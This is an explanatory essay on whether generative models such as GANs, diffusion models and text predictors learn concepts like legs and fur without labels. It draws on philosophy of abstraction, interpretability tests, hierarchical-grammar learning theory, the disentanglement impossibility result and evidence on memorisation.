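# Whether generative models learn abstract concepts such as legs and fur without being taught them

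## What it would mean for a generator to have the concept of a leg

A generative model, or generator, is a computer program that produces new pictures, text or sound resembling the examples it learned from. An image generator can draw a horse with legs and a coat even when nobody marked legs or hair in any of the training photographs. The model received those photographs as grids of coloured dots, yet something in its training led it to put jointed, hoofed columns under the body, in roughly the right number.

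A model that generates pictures of horses may have formed an internal representation of legs that it uses whenever it draws one. Or it may have learned many narrower regularities, such as which colours tend to border which, that together produce a leg even though nothing inside the model represents legs in general. Either could produce a good picture of a horse, so the picture alone doesn't show which the model learned.

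### Training a generator

These generators are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve some score. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies the insides of such networks, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that training strengthens connections after right answers and weakens them after wrong ones, billions of times. What counts as a right answer depends on the kind of generator.

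In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two networks train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated pictures, and gives each one a probability of being real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make those probabilities more accurate, and adjusts the generator to raise the probability that its own pictures get. The generator has no direct access to the photographs and receives only the corrections that pass back through the discriminator. If it produces horses without legs, the discriminator can easily tell them from real ones, so the corrections favour something more leg-like.

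A diffusion model learns to remove noise, or random speckle, from pictures. During training, the computer mixes a photograph with noise according to the formula *noisy picture = a × photograph + b × noise*, where a² + b² = 1 and a larger b means a noisier picture. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and estimates the noise. Its error is the squared difference between the estimate and the noise added, averaged over the pixels. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps until an image remains.

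Text models mostly learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given "the horse lifted its front", the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If that token was "leg", a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7 and a probability of 0.05 costs about 3.0. (Some image generators use the same method, with coded patches of a picture in place of words.)

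None of these scores has a term for legs, so getting a leg right matters only to the extent that it improves the score. OpenAI argued in a 2016 essay that this kind of pressure could push a model to discover the structure of its data, but the scores do not determine what form that discovery takes.

Researchers look for concepts in a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A layer of an image network typically contains hundreds of units, or channels, and each unit produces a small map with one activation for each region of the picture. A layer of 512 units with maps of 32 by 32 cells has 524,288 activations for a single image. A simple unit might sweep a small grid of weights across the picture and produce high activations wherever there is a vertical edge.

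A feature can be a single unit that responds to one kind of content, or a direction across many units, meaning a fixed weighting of their activations that rises and falls with the content. Directions matter for legs because there may be no single "leg unit". *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015) started from the hypothesis that object-detection networks encode parts in the joint activity of many units. Clustering that activity produced groups of similar-looking image patches that appeared to match object parts.

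### Degrees of supervision

Whether anyone taught a model about legs is a matter of degree. People can give a model several kinds of help:

| What people supply | What it adds about legs |
|---|---|
| A raw pile of images | Nothing beyond the pixels |
| A collection sorted to show only horses | No mention of legs, but most pictures contain some, in much the same place |
| Class labels such as "horse" or "sofa" | Which pictures belong together, with no word about their parts |
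| Captions such as "a grey horse lifting a front leg" | That a leg is present, in some pictures, though not where |
| Part masks | Which pixels are leg |

Explicit supervision here means the kind in the bottom row, where someone marks the concept itself. A model that learns from images alone, with no labels or captions, is called unconditional, and nobody has taught it what a leg is. But a person who selects only pictures of horses for its training still helps it. The model doesn't have to learn that horses form a kind, and its training images show legs under bodies far more often than a random sample of photographs would.

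The claim that generative models learn concepts without being taught them is only partly true of text-to-image generators, which learn from captioned pictures. Nobody outlined the legs in those pictures, but some captions include the word "leg", which hints that legs are worth distinguishing from other things. How much this hint contributes is an empirical question. A text-only model is a stranger case because its training data contains the word "leg" but no images of legs.

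The object-detection networks of the 2015 study belong in the middle of the table. They were trained with labels for whole objects but not for parts, and they still formed groupings that resembled parts. This gives some support to the idea that a generator could learn legs by itself, but does not show it, because object labels already reward a network for detecting whatever distinguishes a horse from a sofa.

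A network's design can also help it learn such concepts. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that this builds in a general assumption that the exact location of a feature seldom matters to what an object is. Such a network can respond to a hoof in one corner of the frame without having been shown a hoof there. The assumption isn't specific to legs or animals, but it means that a network said to have learned "from pixels alone" still started with an assumption about images.

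### Why fur is easier than legs

Fur is a material, and a small square cropped from a photograph of a horse's flank or neck is enough to identify it. The pattern repeats, so one photograph contains hundreds of samples, and moving the square a little changes nothing important.

A leg is part of a body, and a small square cut from the middle of one shows only fur, or a brown vertical band that could also be a branch or a fence post. Something is a leg because it connects to the animal's trunk at one end and usually to the ground at the other, has joints in between, and holds the animal up. A leg's outline is very different in a standing horse and a galloping one, and grass or another leg may hide half of it. A still photograph shows a leg's function only through its effects on posture.

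One experiment that Buckner discusses shows how simply a network can represent texture. Researchers took a network trained only to recognise objects and recorded which filters in each layer tended to respond together. These correlations captured the "style" of a painting well enough to redraw a photograph in the manner of Van Gogh. A similar record would capture much of the appearance of fur, since it keeps the pattern and discards the layout, but it would be nearly useless for a leg, which is defined mostly by its layout.

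Some evidence from a much simpler setting suggests that networks form representations of larger wholes only when the training task requires them. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) describes networks that learned to fill in missing tokens on a board, where groups of tokens made up small objects and small objects made up composite ones. Networks trained only on scattered gaps did not develop a linearly separable representation of the composites (one that a simple weighted sum of activations could pick out), and they could not use the composite to restore a small object that was missing entirely. According to the study, networks that do form such representations use them only when local information is insufficient. If the same holds for photographs, missing fur is like a scattered gap, which a network can fill from the neighbouring pixels,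 while a missing leg is more like a missing object, which the network can restore only if it has some knowledge of the horse.

Fur is still not a trivial concept. Dry grass and shag carpet look like fur in a small enough patch of an image, and a model that groups all three together has a concept of something stringy and brown rather than of fur. Recognising the texture is also not the same as knowing that fur grows on animals and keeps them warm.

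### Abstract ideas, from Locke to deep networks

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, John Locke held that people form general ideas by leaving out what is peculiar to each thing and keeping what similar things have in common. Their idea of a horse, for example, is their idea of Bucephalus, Alexander's horse, without what was peculiar to him. On this account, the idea of a leg is what remains after removing the particular colour, thickness and bend.

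Locke saw that what remains of an idea once its particular details are removed is odd. The general idea of a triangle, he wrote, must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley quoted the passage in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* and invited readers to check whether they had any such idea. He reported that he did not, and that any hand or eye he imagined had some particular shape and colour. He objected to the abstract idea of an animal too, since its body would have no hair, feathers or scales and yet not be naked.

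Berkeley did allow one sort of abstraction. He could consider a hand or a nose apart from the body, because such parts can exist separately, and he could imagine the upper half of a man joined to the body of a horse. But he denied that he could conceive of a hand with no particular shape. He argued that a particular idea becomes general by standing for all others of its sort, as the inch-long black line in a geometer's diagram stands for every line.

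Any finished picture supports Berkeley, since every leg that a generator draws has a definite colour and bend. But activations need not be pictures, and Buckner thinks Locke's view can be defended on that basis. Each image can be treated as a point in a space where similar images lie close together. If similarity is measured by raw pixels, the categories are tangled, and front and rear views of a single chair can lie far apart. Buckner calls differences of size, position and viewing angle "nuisance variation". He argues that the successive layers of a deep network transform the space until the scattered views of a chair fall into one region, separable from the regions of other things. He defines one format as more abstract than another if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation that interferes with a given range of tasks. The phrase "all and none" describes a region fairly well, though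 it describes a mental image poorly, because a region can contain triangles of every shape without being any of them.

For generators, getting from an abstract category back to a particular example matters more than forming the category. Berkeley's geometer has to produce a suitable example somehow, and Buckner suggests that a network can do so by running its transformations roughly in reverse, from a point in the region for chairs to a particular chair at a particular angle. That requires the details to survive abstraction. Buckner cites an analysis of networks trained on visual discrimination in which the deepest layers held the most accessible information about nuisance properties, such as angle. A network therefore need not lose the chair's angle when it recognises it as a chair.

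Buckner answers Berkeley's objection by showing how a network could have a general representation of legs that is not an impossible picture. This does not show that an unconditional generator has the concept of a leg. The recognition networks central to the argument learned from labelled photographs, and faint, carefully chosen noise can make them misclassify an image that looks unchanged to a person. Buckner also sets aside concepts in the sense associated with the logician Gottlob Frege, which involve shared agreement and public standards of correctness.

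The British philosopher Gareth Evans sets a different requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). In his view, thoughts have reusable parts. His generality constraint holds that someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a conception of. Likewise, someone who can think that John is happy must be able to think that Harry is happy, if they have an idea of Harry.

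The constraint is hard to apply because, as Clapp and Duhau observe in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, it leaves open what kind of ability it demands, what it takes to entertain a thought, and which substitutions a thinker must manage and how many. It is implausible even for people if read strictly on all three points, and close to trivial if read loosely on all of them. Evans excluded category mistakes and conceded that human thought may only approximate the ideal, and *The generality of particular thought* also defends a weaker version. Anyone who applies the constraint to a machine therefore has to say in advance which combinations count.

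### Four tests and a horse generator

These arguments suggest four tests for a claimed concept: generality, separability, use and recombination. A model can pass each test to a greater or lesser degree, and it might pass some and fail others. Suppose an unconditional GAN was trained on a large collection of horse photographs, and a researcher finds a unit whose activation map is bright over the legs.

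Generality means that one representation covers varied instances. To test for it, the researcher asks people to outline the legs in a sample of generated pictures and compares the outlines with the area where the unit is active. The outlines serve only to examine the finished model, so they do not count as supervision. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the two areas divided by their combined area. If the legs cover 1,000 pixels, the unit is active over 900, and 700 of these overlap, the combined area is 1,200 and the IoU is 0.58. The researcher should also calculate the result separately for each pose, because an average can hide poses on which the unit fails. A unit that scores well on standing horses but close to zero on horses lying down represents upright legs at best.

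Separability means that the representation can be told apart from other content. A unit that is active everywhere is active on every leg, but it does not distinguish legs from anything else. In horse photographs, the serious confusions are systematic because legs appear low in the frame, in front of grass, as narrow vertical shapes. A unit that detects narrow dark things near the bottom would work well until a picture included a fence post. The researcher therefore needs fence posts, tails and riders' legs in the sample. The 2015 study of object parts had this difficulty, as most of its clusters responded to between one and four different parts that looked similar.

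When no single unit is enough to identify legs, the researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts "leg" or "not leg" from the activations of the frozen model. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the generator uses it. Bau makes the same distinction when he reduces the study of a network to two questions, "what does it know, and what does it use?"

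A generator uses a representation if changing it changes the output in the way the concept predicts. A researcher can test this by setting the leg unit to zero and generating the same horse again. If the legs vanish and the trunk, head and field stay the same, the unit plays a part in drawing legs. If the whole picture degrades, the unit has a broader role. As a control, switching off an equally active unit chosen at random should leave the legs intact. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the unit may have no effect or other units may carry the same information and compensate for its loss. Setting a fur unit to zero should produce a horse of the right shape with a bare or plastic-looking surface.

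Recombination means that the representation works in new combinations and new numbers. It is the closest of the four to Evans's account, and Berkeley's man-horse would be a difficult case. *SCAN* (2017) describes a network that learns visual concepts largely without supervision. The paper treats a concept as a combination of simpler visual properties, so "apple" refers to small, round and red, and the same properties can be reused in other concepts. This reuse reduces how much the network has to learn, since four properties with ten values each give 10,000 combinations from only 40 learned values.

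For the horse generator, the researcher might try to put pale legs on a dark horse, or bend one foreleg while the other three legs stay straight, choosing combinations that are absent from the training photographs. The researcher should also be able to change the number of legs. Activating the leg representation at a fifth place under the belly should produce a fifth leg, attached and jointed, and suppressing it at one place should leave three. A fifth leg that appears without this intervention is not evidence of the ability, and suggests that the model can draw legs without representing how many there are. Evans requires only recombination among concepts the thinker already has, so a generator trained only on horses does not fail the test because it cannot put their legs on a spider.

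## How predicting pixels can reward learning parts and materials

### Squeezing photographs into a small network

OpenAI's 2016 essay *Generative models* explained why learning to reproduce photographs might lead a network to discover their structure. ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs take up about 200 GB as raw pixels at a size of 256 by 256, while the generators of the time had about 100 million weights, or 100 MB. A network cannot hold the pictures in so little space, so training pushes it "to discover the most salient features of the data". OpenAI expected a network to learn simple regularities first, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to share a colour. The network might learn objects, textures and their likely arrangements later.

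Dividing 100 MB among 1.2 million photographs leaves 83 bytes for each, about the length of a line of text, and a network can probably store less than that. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of text models by training them on random strings. These have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. GPT-type models held about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight for a family of very small models, so the figure depends on the set-up. If image generators have a similar capacity, OpenAI's example leaves 8 to 38 bytes per photograph.

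Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text, using models of different sizes and growing amounts of data. The models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity. Once the data exceeded that capacity, they stored less about individual passages and more about patterns that many passages share. OpenAI's argument predicts this, although the evidence comes from text rather than pictures.

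A shortage of space does not determine which regularities a network finds. The JPEG format, for example, shrinks photographs considerably by exploiting smooth changes of colour, but it contains no information about animals. The data also have to contain something learnable. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare pictures of animals with the same pictures after their pixels have been randomly shuffled. The shuffled pictures take up as much raw space and would not fit into the network either, but training on them produces no complex features because they contain none. Finzi and colleagues therefore distinguish the random content of data from its structural content, which they call epiplexity. They define epiplexity as the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed limit on computation.

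A model's computing power affects whether it benefits from learning a concept like "leg". One of Finzi and colleagues' examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Recognisable shapes appear and travel across the grid, although they are not part of the rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could ignore the shapes and just apply the rules, but a limited observer predicts better by learning the shapes and how they behave. Finzi and colleagues think the same holds for natural data, which someone could in principle simulate from the laws of physics, but only with an unattainable amount of computation. Legs are plausibly a similar case, since a generative model cannot simulate a horse atom by atom.

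The space argument also barely applies to a model that has room for its data. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained the same type of denoising network on sets of between 1 and 100,000 photographs of faces. Networks trained on small sets memorised the photographs, while the one trained on 100,000 removed noise equally well from new faces and from those in its training set. But a network with spare room doesn't have to memorise. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, used networks large enough to store all their training examples, and ended training when the error on unseen examples stopped falling. By then, given enough examples, the networks had learned general rules. A lack of space is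 therefore not the only thing that can lead a model to learn regularities.

### What a denoiser has to estimate

In diffusion models, the pressure comes from the denoising task itself, and a formula describes it exactly. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, write a noisy picture as

x_σ = x + σz

where x is the clean picture as a long list of pixel values, z is random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every pixel, and σ is the strength of the noise. Training then minimises the loss

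ℓ(θ) = E ‖x − x̂(x_σ)‖²

Here θ is the network's weights and x̂(x_σ) is its estimate of the clean picture. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared errors over all pixels, and E means the average over photographs, noise strengths and random draws of noise. Estimating the noise is equivalent, because subtracting the noise from x_σ gives the picture.

The best answer under a squared error is an average. The ideal denoiser returns the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noisy one, weighted by how probable each of them is. A result known as Tweedie's formula gives another expression for this average:

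x̂(x_σ) = x_σ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x_σ)

The first term on the right is the noisy picture itself. The function p_σ is the probability density of noisy pictures, so p_σ(x_σ) measures how common pictures like this one are among all photographs with this much noise. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how fast the logarithm of that density rises as each pixel gets brighter. This gradient, called the score, points from the noisy picture towards more probable ones. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the formula as "nudging" the noisy picture a step of size σ² in the direction of the score.

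A single pixel shows why this average depends on knowing what usually appears in a place. Suppose a pale horse stands in dark grass, and a pixel under its belly is either leg, with a value of +1, or grass, with a value of −1. After the addition of noise, the pixel has a value of 0.5. With light noise (σ = 0.5), that value is about 55 times as probable if the pixel is leg as if it is grass. With heavy noise (σ = 1), it is only 2.7 times as probable. The best estimate also depends on how likely a leg was in that place to begin with:

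| Noise | Estimate if leg and grass are equally likely there | Estimate if leg is nine times as likely there |
|---|---|---|
| Light (σ = 0.5) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Heavy (σ = 1) | 0.46 | 0.92 |

Knowing that legs are common in this place changes the estimate by only 0.03 under light noise, because the pixel's own value nearly determines it, but doubles the estimate under heavy noise. The formula gives the same numbers. With heavy noise, the score is −0.04 in the first column and 0.42 in the second, and adding each to 0.5 gives 0.46 and 0.92.

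In a real picture, heavy noise covers the neighbouring pixels too. The evidence that a leg belongs somewhere then has to come from a wide area, such as the faint outline of a trunk above and a strip of ground below. This matches the experiment with missing tokens on a board, where networks used representations of larger wholes only when local information was insufficient. Fur probably matters more when the noise is light. Single hairs are faint and vanish under a little noise, but a small patch is usually enough to show which way they lie.

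Getting such details wrong has a measurable cost. Kadkhodaie and colleagues proved in their 2023 work on faces that

D(p ‖ p_θ) ≤ ∫ [MSE(f_θ, σ²) − MSE(f\*, σ²)] σ⁻³ dσ

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of pictures, p_θ, is from the true distribution, p. It is zero when the two are the same. On the right, MSE is the mean squared error, f_θ is the trained denoiser, and f\* is the ideal one. The integral adds up the trained denoiser's excess error over the ideal one across all noise levels. If that excess is close to zero at every noise level, the model must generate horses with the right number of legs about as often as they occur in photographs.

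The loss therefore rewards any knowledge of legs that improves the estimate, but two networks could compute the same average in different ways. In their later paper, Kadkhodaie and colleagues reason that a denoiser must learn the patterns in its training pictures to preserve them while removing noise. They also found channels in a trained denoiser that respond to particular kinds of content. But explaining how training could build a general representation of legs requires a theory of learning.

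### Grouping whatever fits the same surroundings

Favero and colleagues developed such a theory from an old idea about words. The program word2vec learns to predict each word's neighbours in a text, so it gives similar representations to words with similar neighbours, such as "horse" and "pony". They argue that diffusion models learn in a similar way, first from pieces of data, then from groups of pieces, and then from groups of those groups.

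Favero and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) explains that such a model might tell us something about photographs because a scene consists of objects, objects of parts, and parts of smaller parts, down to edges and colours. To generate a string, a program replaces one top-level symbol with *s* symbols from the level below, then replaces each of those in turn. After *L* rounds, it has a string of *s*^*L* visible tokens. Each level has *v* symbols, and each symbol has *m* possible expansions, which Favero and colleagues call synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion. The learner sees only the finished strings and has to work out the hidden symbols from them.

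Replacing one synonym of a symbol with another leaves everything above the replacement unchanged, as Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) note in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*. All the synonyms of a symbol therefore occur in the same surroundings with the same frequencies, apart from chance variation in a finite sample. A learner can recover the hidden symbols by grouping the expansions whose surroundings match.

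A toy grammar for animals shows how this could produce a class of legs. Suppose each picture is a vertical strip, and the part in the middle is a pair of patches, one above the other. The pair can be a hoofed limb, a furry limb with a paw, a bare limb with a foot, a hanging tail or a fence post. A learner sees each of them 100 times and counts what lies above and below. These counts are invented for illustration:

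| Middle of the strip | Torso above | Ground below |
|---|---|---|
| Hoofed limb | 97 | 94 |
| Furry limb | 95 | 96 |
| Bare limb | 98 | 93 |
| Tail | 96 | 4 |
| Fence post | 3 | 97 |

The learner can treat each row as a point with the two shares as its coordinates, which puts the hoofed limb at (0.97, 0.94). The three limbs are at most 0.04 apart, while the tail and the post are at least 0.89 from any limb. An ordinary clustering program would group the limbs and leave out the other two. The resulting class has no name. Its members belong together because each fits below a torso and above the ground, even though they don't look alike.

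The class then makes the next level easier to learn. An animal seen from the side has a front limb and a hind limb, and if the grammar allows any of the three kinds of limb in either position, there are nine combinations, most of them rare. Once the learner treats all three kinds as "leg", the nine combinations become one common pattern, a leg beside a leg. The learner can then compare where this pattern appears with where two folded legs appear, find that both fit between a trunk and the ground, and treat standing and lying as two versions of the same lower body.

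Higher levels need more data because the signal gets weaker. Favero and colleagues measure the signal as a correlation: the probability that a certain group of symbols and a certain visible token occur together, minus the probability expected if they were independent. For a group whose connection to the token runs through level ℓ of the hierarchy, the typical size of this correlation is about

1 / √(v³ m^(ℓ+2))

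Chance variation in a sample of *P* training strings has a typical size of about 1 / √(v² m P). A learner can detect the correlation only when it exceeds the chance variation, and setting the two equal gives

P ~ v m^(ℓ+1)

This is the number of training strings a learner needs to recover the hidden symbols at level ℓ − 1. The sign ~ means that the formula leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how the amount of data grows. Each further level multiplies that amount by *m*, because each rule between group and token adds another random choice among *m* synonyms and weakens the connection.

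With 10 symbols per level and 4 synonyms for each, learning the first hidden level takes about 10 × 4³ = 640 strings, the second 2,560 and the third 10,240. If each symbol expands into two and there are four rounds of expansion, those 10,240 strings are enough to learn all the rules, even though the language contains more than 10 billion valid strings, far too many for a learner to collect one at a time.

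The theory applies only if the data have constraints. In the example, the rules use 40 of the 100 possible pairs of symbols at each level. *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) points out that when the rules use every possible combination, the hierarchy puts no constraint on the visible strings. Similarly, if any image patch could appear beside any other, forming a class of legs would not help a learner predict neighboring patches.

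### What the trained models did

Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from the artificial language, generated 1,024 new strings from each model, and checked which rules they obeyed. Models trained on little data produced strings that were correct over short stretches but wrong overall. With more data, the models obeyed the rules of one level after another, and the amount needed for each level grew with *m* as the formula predicts. The amount of data needed by a simple clustering program, which grouped pieces by their correlations, grew in the same way.

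The researchers also studied activations in their network, a U-Net, whose encoder layers reduce the input to a coarser description and whose decoder layers then restore the detail. They replaced pieces of the input with synonyms, measured how much the activations changed, and divided the result by the typical difference between two unrelated inputs. A value near zero means that a layer responds almost identically to the synonyms. As the amount of training data grew, the deeper encoder layers stopped distinguishing synonyms at higher and higher levels, while the decoder layers recovered the differences step by step. This resembles Buckner's suggestion that a network can return from a category to an example by running its transformations roughly in reverse.

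This is good evidence of generality for the artificial language, because one internal state covers several different-looking inputs. The evidence that the models use these states is indirect. The models' outputs began to follow the rules of a level when the models stopped distinguishing the synonyms one level down, but Favero and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the output changed.

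They then trained a diffusion model on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. It first produced textures, then broad areas of colour and vague structures. After 10,000 training steps it drew shapes like objects or parts that did not yet fit together, and by the end it drew coherent scenes. To measure this progress, the researchers compared how the layers of an image-recognition network responded to generated and real pictures. The generated pictures first matched the real ones in the early layers, which respond to small local features, and later in the deeper layers. A diffusion model for text developed in the same order. After 100 million tokens it produced strings of unconnected words, and after a billion, phrases that did not form sensible sentences. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, adds that the theory also predicts a phase transition, or abrupt change, during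 generation, and reports that experiments with images and text confirmed it.

The results with photographs fit the theory, but they are much weaker evidence for it than the results with the artificial language. Coherence spreads from small scales to large ones, as one would expect from any learner that picks up strong local correlations first. The results do not show that the network put different-looking legs into one class.

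Photographs also break several of the assumptions behind the formula. Korchinski and colleagues list some of them: the hierarchy always has the same shape, no piece is ambiguous, and the rules ignore context. In a photograph, a brown vertical band can be a leg or a fence post. Context also matters, because hoofed limbs do not appear under cats. A learner that sees the whole animal therefore has a reason to separate hoofed limbs from furry ones as well as a reason to group them. A generator trained on many species might learn separate classes for horse legs and cat legs that only partly overlap. The basic model also makes all synonyms equally common, as *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* notes, whereas some poses and coats are much rarer than others in photographs.

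The mathematical proofs also don't cover a full diffusion model trained without labels. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep convolutional networks can learn such grammars layer by layer when trained on labeled examples. For training without labels, Favero and colleagues proved the narrower result that one training step in a simple linear model aligns the weights with the correlations in the data. The claim that a full diffusion model goes on to build the hierarchy from such correlations rests on their experiments.

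If the theory is right, discovering parts by predicting pixels takes more data than necessary. Korchinski and colleagues studied networks that predict their own internal representations of the hidden pieces instead of the raw tokens. Once such a network has formed a class of legs, it can learn how legs relate to trunks without going back through individual pixels. The number of strings needed then stays at about *v m*³ at every level, or 640 in the example above, compared with 10,240 for predicting tokens. Experiments with data2vec, an existing method of this type, showed the predicted growth with *m*. Unlike a generator, data2vec does not produce pictures.

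### Why unlabelled data do not single out one set of factors

Even a generator that reproduces its data perfectly may organise them differently from how a person would. OpenAI noted in its essay that training leaves the layout of a GAN's input numbers "underspecified", so the result "might be intricate and highly entangled". Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) turned this concern into a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. In a disentangled representation, each number follows one underlying factor of the data, so changing one factor changes one number.

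Suppose two factors determine every picture of a horse: the length of its legs, *z*₁, and the thickness of its fur, *z*₂. Both have a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the centre, so a plot of many horses is a round cloud. Turning the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

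u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The turned cloud looks the same as before. The two new numbers are still independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But *u*₁ mixes the two factors, so raising it makes both the legs longer and the fur thicker. A horse with legs one standard deviation longer than average and ordinary fur has *z* = (1, 0) and *u* = (0.71, −0.71).

A generator that takes *z*₁ and *z*₂ as its input can draw every horse, and so can one that takes *u*₁ and *u*₂ and turns them back into *z*₁ and *z*₂ before drawing. Both produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so training on pictures alone cannot determine which pair of numbers generated them, however many pictures there are.

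The theorem extends this from Gaussians to any set of two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Locatello and colleagues rescale each factor so that its values spread evenly between 0 and 1, then again so that they follow a bell curve. They rotate the resulting round cloud of points and undo both rescalings. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on all the old ones. Infinitely many rotations do this, so there are infinitely many alternative sets of factors.

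The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models to test how much this matters in practice, using six methods designed to produce disentangled representations and seven collections of simple images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the disentanglement scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers that started each training run. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. The theorem does not depend on the type of model, but the percentages may not hold for GANs or diffusion models, because all six methods were variants of one older type of generator, the variational autoencoder.

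The turned numbers still contain leg length as (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/√2, a fixed weighting of the two, and a probe trained with labels would find it easily. But the pictures alone give no reason to treat that direction as more natural than any other. Finding a "leg length" direction with the help of labelled examples therefore shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model itself separates leg length from fur.

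Further assumptions can make the answer unique. If the factors do not follow bell curves and the pictures depend on them linearly, a method called independent component analysis can recover them. For example, two evenly spread factors form a square cloud, and turning it by 45 degrees produces a visibly different shape, a diamond. The method requires linearity because the rescaling in the theorem's proof can turn the diamond back into a square. Photographs do not depend linearly on leg length, so this method cannot settle the matter for them.

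Locatello and colleagues suggest other sources of help that unrelated photographs don't provide. In a video, the angle of a horse's leg changes from frame to frame while its fur stays the same, which can help a model separate the two. Pairs of pictures known to share a factor would also help, as would the ability to change one thing in a scene and observe the result.

An image generator has assumptions built in by its architecture and by the way training adjusts its weights. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts that real data may have structure that leads some models to learn the true factors rather than a mixture of them. The small filters of a convolutional network favour features tied to a particular region of the image, such as a leg, over features that are not, such as a mixture of leg length and fur thickness. This may be one reason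 to expect units that represent parts more often than the theorem alone would suggest.

The study of faces shows how strong such biases can be. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two denoisers on separate sets of 100,000 photographs, and the two networks generated nearly identical faces from the same starting noise, but similar outputs do not prove that the networks use the same internal features. When the team trained denoisers on artificial images that called for a different solution, the networks still partly used their usual wave-like patterns along edges and across smooth areas. A network's architecture can therefore impose a form of representation that the data do not require.

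The artificial grammar avoids the problem because its hidden symbols are discrete and each visible group belongs to exactly one of them, so they can't be shifted slightly the way a round cloud can be turned by a few degrees. Korchinski and colleagues proved that a clustering program recovers every hidden level below the top with high probability, if the surroundings of different symbols are distinct enough and each permitted group is common enough. The program doesn't name the classes it finds, so a person still has to inspect one to see that it contains legs. It can't recover the top level because nothing in this grammar surrounds a whole picture, so unlabelled examples don't show which complete patterns belong to the same kind.

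## Copying and patch-matching as a rival explanation

A generator with no representation of a leg might still draw a convincing one. It could copy a whole photograph of a horse from its training set, or assemble a horse from small pieces of many photographs, choosing each piece because it fits the pieces around it. For example, it could place a knee below a patch of brown hair, then a hoof on grass below the knee.

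The copying and patch-matching explanation requires fewer assumptions than the theory that networks group different-looking legs into one class. For some small networks, it also predicts the pixels of individual pictures with surprising accuracy.

### Why a perfect denoiser would only copy

For a denoiser that fits a finite training set perfectly, the only clean pictures that could lie behind a noisy one are the training photographs themselves, x₁ to x_N. Its estimate is their weighted average:

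x̂(x_σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x_σ − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x_σ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the photographs closest to the noisy picture. Suppose the squared distance from the noisy picture to photograph A is 2 less than the squared distance to photograph B. A's weight is then 2.7 times B's at σ = 1 and 55 times B's at σ = 0.5, the same ratios as for the leg and grass pixel, and nearly 9 million times B's at σ = 0.25. Each step of generation moves the picture towards the weighted average, and so closer to A, which increases A's weight further, until the picture is an exact copy of A.

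A network that can only copy the training photographs therefore has the lowest training loss. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that anything original in a diffusion model's output must come from its failure to fully minimize this loss. The question is then why this failure produces plausible new horses rather than a mess. The network may have learned what horses are made of, but there are other possible explanations.

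### Ruling out whole photographs

Networks do copy when they are trained on few examples. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used smaller training sets in their comparison of two denoisers trained on separate sets of faces. With 1 to 100 photographs per set, each network produced near-copies of its own training pictures, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled particular training faces but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled the closest photograph in either set. The team had filtered out duplicates, and found similar results with pictures of bedrooms.

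A face that both networks draw cannot be a copy of a photograph that only one of them was trained on. This is strong evidence against whole-picture copying at that scale.

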